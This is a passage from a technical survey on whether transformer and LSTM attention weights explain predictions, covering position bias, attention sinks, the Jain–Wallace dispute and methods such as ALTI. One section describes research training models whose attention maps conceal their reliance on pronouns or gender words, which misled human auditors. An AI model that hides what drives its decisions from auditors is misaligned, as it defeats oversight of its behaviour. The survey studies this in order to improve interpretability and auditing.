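These designs make attention maps look more sensible, but they also change how to read them. With a learned sink, rescaling each row to sum to 1 would hide how little attention the tokens received in total. With gated attention, a map could show a weight of 0.8 on "heatwave" for a head whose gate is at 0.01, because the gate takes over the role of the sink weight but doesn't appear on the map.

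### Three tokens and two layers

Removing every sink would still leave the effect of the causal mask. Take three tokens in a model where each position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. The attention matrix in every layer is then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, the last position draws equally on all three tokens. In the second layer it again draws equally on three positions, but these now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only token 1, half of position 2 comes from token 1, and so does a third of position 3. Token 1's total share is therefore

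$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = 0.61 .$$

Token 2 gets 0.28 and token 3 gets 0.11. The tokens' content doesn't affect these shares, because each position attends equally to every token visible to it. With rollout's half-and-half residual mixing, the shares for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44.

The table extends the calculation to more layers and adds a case where attention supplies only a tenth of each layer's output and the residual connection supplies the rest. Each entry gives the shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3 at the last position.

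| Layers | No residual | Half residual | Nine-tenths residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 / 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.07 / 0.06 / 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.97 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.18 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.15 / 0.66 |
| 12 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.21 / 0.44 |

Weight can move only from a later token to an earlier one, so any weight that reaches the first token stays there. Stronger residual connections slow this movement and can produce a U shape, as in the bottom right entry, where the first and last tokens both get more weight than the middle one.

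The causal mask can raise the average weight of early tokens, even in a single layer, if the attention map averages over all positions. With ten tokens and even attention, the first token gets weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which average 0.29. The last token gets weight only from the last position, so its average is 0.01. Using only the weights from the forecasting position avoids this problem.

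### The limit in deep models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that attention need not be even for this to happen. Let $P^{(t)}$ be the product of the attention matrices up to layer $t$. Under a causal mask and the assumptions below, for every position $i$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} P^{(t)}_{i1} = 1, \qquad P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } 1 < j \le i ,$$

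where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. In words, all the weight eventually goes to the first token, and every other token's share shrinks exponentially with depth.

The theorem describes a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward networks. It assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded however many layers there are. These limits keep the attention scores bounded, so the softmax gives every visible token at least some minimum weight, and each layer passes some weight on to the first token.

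Other masks change the result. If each position can see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the weight still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, the weight ends up spread over all $K$ of them. A forecaster whose whole history forms such a block would therefore have no built-in drift towards its earliest observation. Wu and colleagues also show that position encodings favouring nearby tokens work against the drift.

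Real language models don't behave as the theorem predicts, even with dozens of layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by the residual connections. They let the share of attention in each layer, $\lambda_t$, vary, and replace rollout's equal mixture with

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)} .$$

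They measure $\lambda_t$ in the trained model. If $X$ is the state before attention and $Y$ is what attention adds, the share is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X+Y\rVert + \lVert Y\rVert - \lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X+Y\rVert} ,$$

where the bars denote length. Suppose $X$ has length 10 and $Y$ has length 1. If they point the same way, $\lambda_t$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. If they are at right angles it is about 0.05, and if they point in opposite directions it is 0.

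In a model of unlimited depth, and under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the weight collapses onto the first token if the sum of the shares over all layers, $\sum_t \lambda_t$, is infinite, and doesn't if the sum is finite. Any fixed positive share gives an infinite sum, so a residual connection of constant strength only delays the collapse. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 and would prevent it, but Herasimchyk and colleagues don't claim that real models follow such a pattern. For models of ordinary depth, the useful result is that the total amount of mixing, not the number of layers by itself, governs how far the weight drifts.

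### How well the theory matches real models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using each of three collections of text. For each position, they measured how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in the token there, and averaged the result over many passages. They compared this profile with the one each version of rollout predicts. The distance between two profiles is how far weight would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the passage's length.

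| Residual connection in rollout | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

Without residuals, rollout puts nearly all the weight on the first token, so a distance of 0.62 means the measured influence was centred a little over 60 percent of the way through the passage. Rollout with half residuals was hardly better. With measured residuals, its prediction was closer to the measured profile than either alternative in all 30 combinations, and often reproduced the profile's U shape.

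Half of the models use ALiBi, which lowers attention scores by a fixed amount for each step of distance. For these models, the researchers set the content-dependent part of the score to zero, which left only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured residual shares to predict the profile. On the main collection of text, the predicted profile was still within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured one, so a large part of the average pattern of influence does not depend on the tokens' content.

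This success in predicting average profiles doesn't validate rollout as an explanation of a single input. The ALiBi version would make the same prediction for two passages of the same length, even if the decisive word came third in one and ninetieth in the other. An attribution method has to tell such passages apart. The experiments also covered only language models, and the pattern might differ in forecasters, which often have shorter sequences and fewer layers.

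The measured profiles show that position bias extends beyond attention maps, since the predictions were more sensitive to tokens at the start and end than to those in the middle. A forecasting model might likewise depend heavily on its first observation because of its architecture. An attention map that highlighted this observation would correctly show its influence, but that influence would come from its position rather than anything special about that month or year.

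### Why deleting the first column isn't enough

A common response to a bright first column is to delete it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This discards the factor $1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}}$, which determines how much each head contributes. For example, two heads might each attend to a sink, a text and a price history, where the sink's value vector is zero and the other two value vectors are equal in size.

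| | Sink | Text | History | Text after rescaling | History after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

After rescaling, the two heads average to an even split between text and history, but the text actually contributes 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23 and the history 0.77. The discrepancy arises because rescaling counts a nearly inactive head as much as a fully active one. Deleting the sink's column without rescaling would preserve the right proportions here, but only because the sink's value is zero. For a token like the one in Chronos-Bolt, deletion would hide a real contribution.

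Deletion also leaves any sinks at other positions in place, and it doesn't undo the drift across layers. In the three-token example without residuals, removing token 1 and rescaling leaves 0.71 for token 2 and 0.29 for token 3, although attention was even in each layer.

### Checks for a forecaster

A safer approach is to change content and position separately and see how the weights respond. For the earnings model, one could swap the first-year records of two people and leave everything else unchanged. If the weight on the first year stays the same, it comes from the position. This is better than shuffling the years of one career, which can produce sequences unlike anything the model saw in training. Still, moving a single distinctive year, such as one with a job change, would show whether the weight follows that year.

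Shifting the window gives more realistic inputs. If the ten-year history starts one year later, a job change in fifth place moves to fourth, and attention weight that depends on content should move with it. But the predicted year also moves one year later, so the job change is further in the past relative to the forecast. Dropping the first year and keeping the end of the window fixed avoids this, because each remaining year moves one place earlier in the sequence but stays the same distance from the forecast. If the new first year receives the large weight that the old one had, position is the likely cause.

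If removing the first year worsened the forecast, that would not show that its content mattered. Language models that keep only the most recent tokens in memory perform badly, and Bae and colleagues describe earlier work in which also keeping a few initial tokens recovered much of the loss, even though those tokens weren't informative. Removing the first token may deprive the heads of their attention sink. Replacing the first year with another person's would test this explanation. If removal harms the forecast and replacement doesn't, the model needs a token in that position but makes little use of its content.

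The last check is to compare each person's attention weights with the average weight at each position across many people. This average shows how much attention the first year typically receives, and only departures from it can reflect an individual career. A constant series is a poor substitute for this baseline because repeated inputs can make an attention sink disappear, as they did in Llama 2 and Bloom.

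One can also calculate rollout for perfectly even attention. With ten tokens, six layers and half residuals, which matches the size of the earnings model, the last position would get 49 percent of its content from the first year and 3 percent from the tenth. A rollout weight of 0.45 on the first year would therefore be lower than if the model ignored content, so it would not by itself show that the model favors the start of people's careers.

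## Does a prediction depend on the inputs with high attention?

We can't tell how much a model depends on a token from whether the token's attention weight comes from its position or its content. The dispute over whether predictions generally depend on highly attended inputs began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* tested the idea on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

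Most of the models in the dispute were not transformers. Typically, an LSTM processes the text in both directions and produces a state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each state a weight, and the output layer receives only the weighted average:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. Each prediction has only one set of weights, so there are no heads or layers to choose between, and no residual connection lets content bypass attention. But each state already contains information from the surrounding words. Among forecasting models, the Temporal Fusion Transformer comes closest to this design.

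### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when each word is deleted in turn.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0 means they agree on half. For tasks with two classes, the table gives the average for the second class (positive reviews, hockey and patients with diabetes).

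| Task | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing of words: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The last column shows results for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. Its figures are higher, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information between words.

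One objection is that $\tau$ counts every pair of words, including pairs drawn from hundreds of irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, typically by more than 0.2. They conceded that attention might still identify the top few words. Similarly, rollout and SHAP agreed only near the top of their rankings in Biccari and colleagues' age models.

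Another objection is that gradients may be wrong. Jain and Wallace said they did not treat gradients as the truth, and *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites evidence that gradient-based methods can mislead. The survey also describes a comparison in which established attribution methods agreed only slightly with one another, so disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention. The leave-one-out result is harder to dismiss because it measures an actual change in the prediction, but it misses redundancy. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either word alone may not change the prediction, and both will then look unimportant.

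### Removing the largest weights first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less strict standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the states that the attention layer receives, regardless of which words those states represent. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

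The first test removed one attention weight at a time from recurrent models whose last attention layer assigns a weight to each sentence. In 8 to 12 percent of documents, removing the highest weight changed the decision and removing a random weight did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carry some information about which sentences are important. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the decision.

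The second test removed weights from the largest down until the decision changed. This usually took fewer removals than removing weights in random order. Ranking the weights by gradient (how strongly the predicted class responds to a change in each weight) did better still in every model with an encoder that mixes information across words, where it needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals. This again suggests that mixing is part of the problem.

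Many decisions changed only after most of the weights were removed, but that alone is weak evidence about attention. If all ten sentences of a question are about sport, the one left after nine removals will still indicate sport, whatever the order of removal. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence because it shows that removing fewer weights could have changed the decision.

The gradient order also has a built-in advantage because it accounts for whether an input supports or opposes the prediction. Suppose a review is positive overall, but its most heavily weighted sentence is a complaint. The attention order starts badly because it removes the complaint first, which strengthens the positive prediction, while the gradient order leaves the complaint until last. The complaint still mattered, since it held the rating down. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a looser definition of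 importance would count influence towards any class. Their results are therefore better evidence against reading a high weight as support for the prediction than against reading it as influence of some kind.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to produce different predictions. To test this, they kept each trained model's states and replaced only the attention weights. In one film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Across 100 random shuffles of the weights, the output changed by a median of only 0.006.

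Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of the original output for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many inputs the search came close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was". They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading if one highlighting "was" fits the prediction equally well.

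The main exception was records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the attention weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records strongly indicate the disease, so the prediction depends on them.

The criterion is lenient when a model is confident. If the original probability is 0.01, any probability between 0 and 0.02 counts as the same prediction. Alternative weights could therefore make the model rate the review as much more negative and still meet the criterion.

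*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) identifies another reason why shuffling has little effect, which is that the states of an LSTM often resemble each other. Write each state as $h_t = m + e_t$, where $m$ is the part they share. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = m + \sum_t \alpha_t e_t .$$

The shared part reaches the output in full regardless of the weights, just as the bank returns did in Chen and colleagues' model. The weights affect only how much each difference $e_t$ contributes. One remedy in the paper removes the component of each new state that points along the mean of the earlier states. Another rewards the model during training for producing more varied states. According to Bibal and colleagues, both made the attention weights more faithful.

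### Why the weights need not be unique

Attention weights can also have exact alternatives when every value vector is different. Brunner and colleagues proved this for transformers. Consider one position in one head, with $n$ tokens to draw on and value vectors of $d$ numbers each. Changing every weight $\alpha_j$ by an amount $\delta_j$ gives valid new weights and leaves the head's output unchanged if

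$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \delta_j > 0 \ \text{for every } j .$$

The first condition gives $d$ equations, one for each number in a value vector, and the second adds one more. If the number of tokens $n$ is greater than $d + 1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so at least $n - d - 1$ independent changes satisfy both conditions. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive and meets the third condition.

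With four tokens and two-dimensional value vectors, the attention weights can change in one way without changing the output. In this example, weights A and B both give the output $(0.5, 0.5)$.

| Token | Value vector | Weights A | Weights B | Effective attention | Correction that sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
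| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A heatmap of A would highlight tokens 1 and 4, and a heatmap of B would highlight tokens 2 and 3, but the head would pass the same output to later layers in both cases.

The value vectors in BERT have 64 numbers, so the result applies to any passage of at least 66 tokens. At 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) proves that even equal weights can be changed in this way. A weather model with 640 tokens is well above the minimum number of tokens for ordinary head sizes. A forecasting model with ten yearly tokens is below the minimum if its value vectors have at least nine numbers, and its weights are then unique unless the vectors happen to be related in a special way.

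Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, by subtracting the projection of the weights onto the null space of the value vectors. They called the remainder effective attention. Its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the example, A and B have the same effective attention, which ranks token 4 first and gives token 1 nothing because its value is zero. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) uses a different projection, which keeps the sum at 1. It gives all four tokens 0.25 for both A and B. Since the two methods rank the tokens differently, neither can be said to recover the one true set of weights.

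In BERT, raw attention to the marker that separates two passages peaks in the middle layers. Brunner and colleagues found that this peak disappears in effective attention. Sun and Marasović compared raw and effective attention on several language tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021), and also found effective attention less tied to the separator.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that alternative weights should count only if the head could produce them from its own queries and keys. This condition may rule out some of the alternatives in Brunner and colleagues' proof, because with the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers can't produce every possible attention pattern over 500 tokens.

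The actual weights can still affect the output when different weights would produce the same output. An investor could have earned the same return from different shares, but her return still came from the shares she held. In the example, moving 0.1 of weight from token 1 to token 4 changes the output from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0.6)$, even though a different change to the weights would leave it unchanged.

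### Would a trained model produce such weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made a similar point in *Attention is not not Explanation*, their reply to Jain and Wallace. They accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Second, attention might offer "an explanation; not *the* explanation", in which case finding another would not refute the first. An average IMDB review has 179 weights but only one prediction, so many combinations of weights will produce the same prediction.

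Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM. The simplest retrains the model with all attention weights equal. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. This removes some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, including the very low correlations for baseball and hockey.

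Another test measures how much attention weights vary when the same model is trained from eight random starting points. For short film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable.

The third test freezes the LSTM's attention weights and uses them in a simpler model that can't combine information from different words. If the weights identify important words, they should help this model too. The fourth trains an adversary, a complete second model that imitates the first model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text is

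$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is a measure of the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pushes the weights apart. The table shows F1 scores. The last four columns are for the simpler model with different sources of attention weights.

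| Dataset | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple, equal | Simple, own | Simple, from LSTM | Simple, from adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

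On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights must contain information about which words matter for the task. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not an equally good explanation.

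That conclusion goes a little too far. The adversary can put its weight on a comma whose hidden state summarises the neighbouring words. The simple model gets only the comma, so the same weights are useless to it, even though they correctly describe how the adversary calculates its output. The test shows whether weights point to useful words, not whether they are faithful to a particular model. The adversary was also rather extreme.

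Less extreme adversaries support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, one adversary's attention diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average, yet its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was 0.906. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to imitate the original without pushing it to change its attention, its predictions still differed by 0.011. Very different weights therefore reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such models exist, but found that searching for different weights separately for each text had made attention seem considerably easier to change than it is.

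The joint retrospective *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023) recounts Jain's reply. He agreed that researchers should study the whole attention mechanism rather than a single set of weights, but asked why they then present heatmaps of a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid explanations, but asked whether attention reveals which of them the model used.

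### Models trained to hide their attention

An alternative set of weights would be more troubling if a model really produced it while relying on something else. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to do exactly that. They chose a set of words in each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \log(1 - \text{total attention on the chosen words}).$$

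The penalty is 0 when those words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 100%. In one task, the label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography, so a model had to use the pronouns to be consistently right. In another, the researchers appended an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and penalised attention to the review. The results below are for BERT, with accuracy and attention in percent. Attention is the total on the chosen words in the head that gave them the most.

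| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy without them | Normal training: accuracy, attention | With penalty: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a biography | Pronouns | 72.8 | 100, 99.7 | 99.9, below 0.001 |
| Sentiment of a review | The review | 50.4 | 90.8, 96.2 | 90.7, below 0.01 |
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0 | 97.2, 99.7 | 97.1, below 0.001 |
| Graduate admission | Rank and percentile | 68.2 | 74.7, 28.9 | 76.7, 0.6 |

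The first two rows are the strongest evidence, because accuracy falls sharply without the chosen words. These models depend on inputs that appear irrelevant in their attention maps. Unlike Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, these weights come from the models' own calculations, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection doesn't apply.

Pruthi and colleagues also traced how two simpler models used the pronouns while giving them little attention. The LSTM moved information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before attention was applied, so setting the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero left more than 99 percent of its gender predictions correct. A model with no LSTM couldn't move information this way and instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer. Setting the same weights to zero cut its accuracy to about 50 percent. In one version, a pronoun received 0.8 percent of the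 attention, so its vector would have to be 124 times as long as the average of the others to contribute equally.

Hiding attention sometimes lowered performance. The LSTM's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent. In English-to-German translation, a mild penalty cut attention to the matching source words from 20.6 to 7.0 percent and lowered the quality score only slightly, from 24.4 to 23.7, but a stronger penalty lowered the quality score to 20.6.

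The altered maps also convinced people. Three graduate students looked at 50 examples from the physician-or-surgeon task with each kind of map. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw normal attention, and none when they saw the penalised model's attention. They rated the penalised model's maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00 for the normal maps). Three people is a very small sample, but such maps could clearly mislead an auditor.

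These experiments show that a low attention weight doesn't prove that a model ignores an input. A bank, for example, couldn't use an attention map to prove that its loan model disregards an applicant's sex. The experiments don't show that ordinary training hides a model's dependence on an input in this way, since an ordinary loss doesn't reward hiding it.

### Why results differ between tasks

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that the negative results come partly from the choice of task. When a model classifies a single text, it has no question to match against the words, so the weight on each word depends only on the states. The paper compares attention here to a gate that scales each state before the model adds them. Other parts of the network can do the same scaling, so changing the weights has little effect. When there are two texts, such as an article and a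 question, the weights on the article must change with the question, which is harder for other parts of the network to do.

How much a prediction depends on the attention weights may vary by task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites evidence that making the weights equal substantially worsens translation, while randomizing them hardly affects text classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversarial models with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the attention did not change. The weights may be harder to replace in these tasks, or this training method may not have worked.

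But a model can need attention even when its attention weights don't rank the inputs well by their effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace's correlations for questions about CNN articles were among their lowest, even though that task involves two texts.

Cross-attention from a time series to a news report resembles question answering more than review classification, so results from single-text tasks may understate how much a forecast depends on the inputs with high attention. Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones is still a sensible first test for any forecasting model. Lim and colleagues tried a similar test with a fixed attention matrix.

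### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova questioned the point of the dispute. Most of these studies are meant to find which inputs matter for a prediction, and attribution methods exist for that purpose. Methods such as integrated gradients account for the whole path from the input to the output, while attention weights describe one step of it. Speed is also a weak argument for attention, because computing a gradient usually takes only one additional backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers who judge attention by its agreement with gradients don't use the gradients instead.

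Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention to improve accuracy anyway, so an explanation that came with it would be useful. They add that the dispute led to designs with more faithful weights. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attribution methods also have problems. For example, deleting words produces text unlike the training data, so a prediction may change only because the input looks strange. Their argument is strongest for someone who wants to rank inputs. They consider it perfectly reasonable to study attention to learn its role in a model.

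### What counts as an explanation

Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation should be plausible or faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers require only plausibility. In that case, it is no objection that very different weights can give the same prediction, and people have to judge the attention maps. Jain and Wallace wanted faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such alternative weights are a fair concern by that standard.

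The evidence on plausibility is also mixed. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which people largely agreed on whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a prediction. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention maps helped people trust and rely on the model appropriately. They considered only tasks where attention correlated well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for those tasks.

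Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, go further and argue that attention layers can't provide causal explanations at all. As Bastings and Filippova summarise the argument, a causal explanation requires changing attention while everything else stays the same, which a neural network doesn't allow. This seems too strong for the models in the dispute, since Jain and Wallace did change the weights while holding the states fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a harder problem, that the model may never produce the resulting combination of weights and states on its own.

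By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that LSTM attention can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and the model. They also pointed out that the question is much harder for transformers. A language model with 40 layers of 40 heads computes 160,000 sets of weights for an input of 100 tokens, while the models in the dispute computed one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and tests it by intervening on the attention of language models.

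## Do methods that add values and gradients to attention explain more?

Bastings and Filippova recommended attribution methods over attention weights for ranking inputs. Other researchers keep the attention weights but add some of the information that an attention map leaves out. The simplest addition is the size of the value vectors. More elaborate methods also account for the residual connection, the sensitivity of the output, or the whole network.

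### Value norms

Kobayashi and colleagues score a token by the length of the vector it contributes:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert ,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the output projection. This gives the right order in the earlier two-token example, where the token with a weight of 0.9 contributed less than the token with 0.1. It needs only one ordinary run of the model.

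The measure also corrects for BERT's large weights on the separator, whose vectors are short. Larger weights also tend to go with shorter vectors, though less strongly, for the opening marker (rank correlation −0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25). Measured by vector length, all these tokens generally contributed little, which supports the no-op account of attention sinks.

BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. An attention map would therefore not show most of this discounting of common words.

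In a German-to-English translation model, norms gave more accurate word alignments than attention weights did. The choice of layer also matters. In one example, when the model had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", early layers attended to "ein" (German for "a") and later layers to "Schüler" (German for "student").

Value norms measure length but not direction, which is their main weakness. A long vector may cancel another one or point in a direction that later layers don't use. The norms also describe one layer at a time and are the same for every output.

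### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, take direction into account by comparing each contribution with the layer's result. Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Let $y_i$ be the vector at position $i$ after attention, the residual connection and normalisation. Apart from constants, $y_i$ is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position $j$. The vector for position $i$ itself includes what the residual connection carries over. ALTI measures how close each of these vectors is to the total and converts the results into shares:

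$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1 , \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik})} .$$

The subscript 1 means adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Squaring them, as ordinary length does, would let a few very large entries dominate. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does with attention. Unlike rollout, it doesn't have to assume that attention and the residual connection count equally, because the calculation already includes the size of each.

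Suppose three tokens contribute $(4, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, which add up to $(2, 2)$. Ranking by length puts the first token highest. ALTI scores the first two tokens zero and gives all the credit to the third, because only its contribution is close to the total. This is reasonable insofar as the first two nearly cancel. But removing the first token alone would change the total to $(-2, 2)$, so a token with a score of zero can still affect the result.

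Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT by removing the highest-ranked tokens, up to half of the text, and averaging the drop in the probability of the predicted class (higher is better). They also measured the drop when they kept only those tokens (lower is better). Each entry below gives the two results in that order. The row for norms uses a later version of Kobayashi and colleagues' measure that includes the residual connection and normalisation, multiplied across layers.

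| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| Norms | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.148 / 0.115 | 0.082 / 0.057 | 0.273 / 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI did best on both measures in all four datasets. The paper reports its Yelp score as 0.255 in one place and 0.221 in another, but either would be the highest. Most of ALTI's advantage over norms seems to come from comparing each vector with the total, because it still scored 0.300 on the first SST-2 measure with ordinary length in the formula.

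ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. This consistency is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because models that make the same predictions may calculate them differently.

ALTI needs no gradients, but it needs a vector for every pair of positions, which is about 262,000 vectors per layer for a 512-token text. It leaves out both what the feed-forward networks do to the content and the classifier that turns the final vector into a prediction. It therefore can't give separate scores for "positive" and "negative", or for the median and the 90th percentile of a forecast.

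### Gradient-weighted attention

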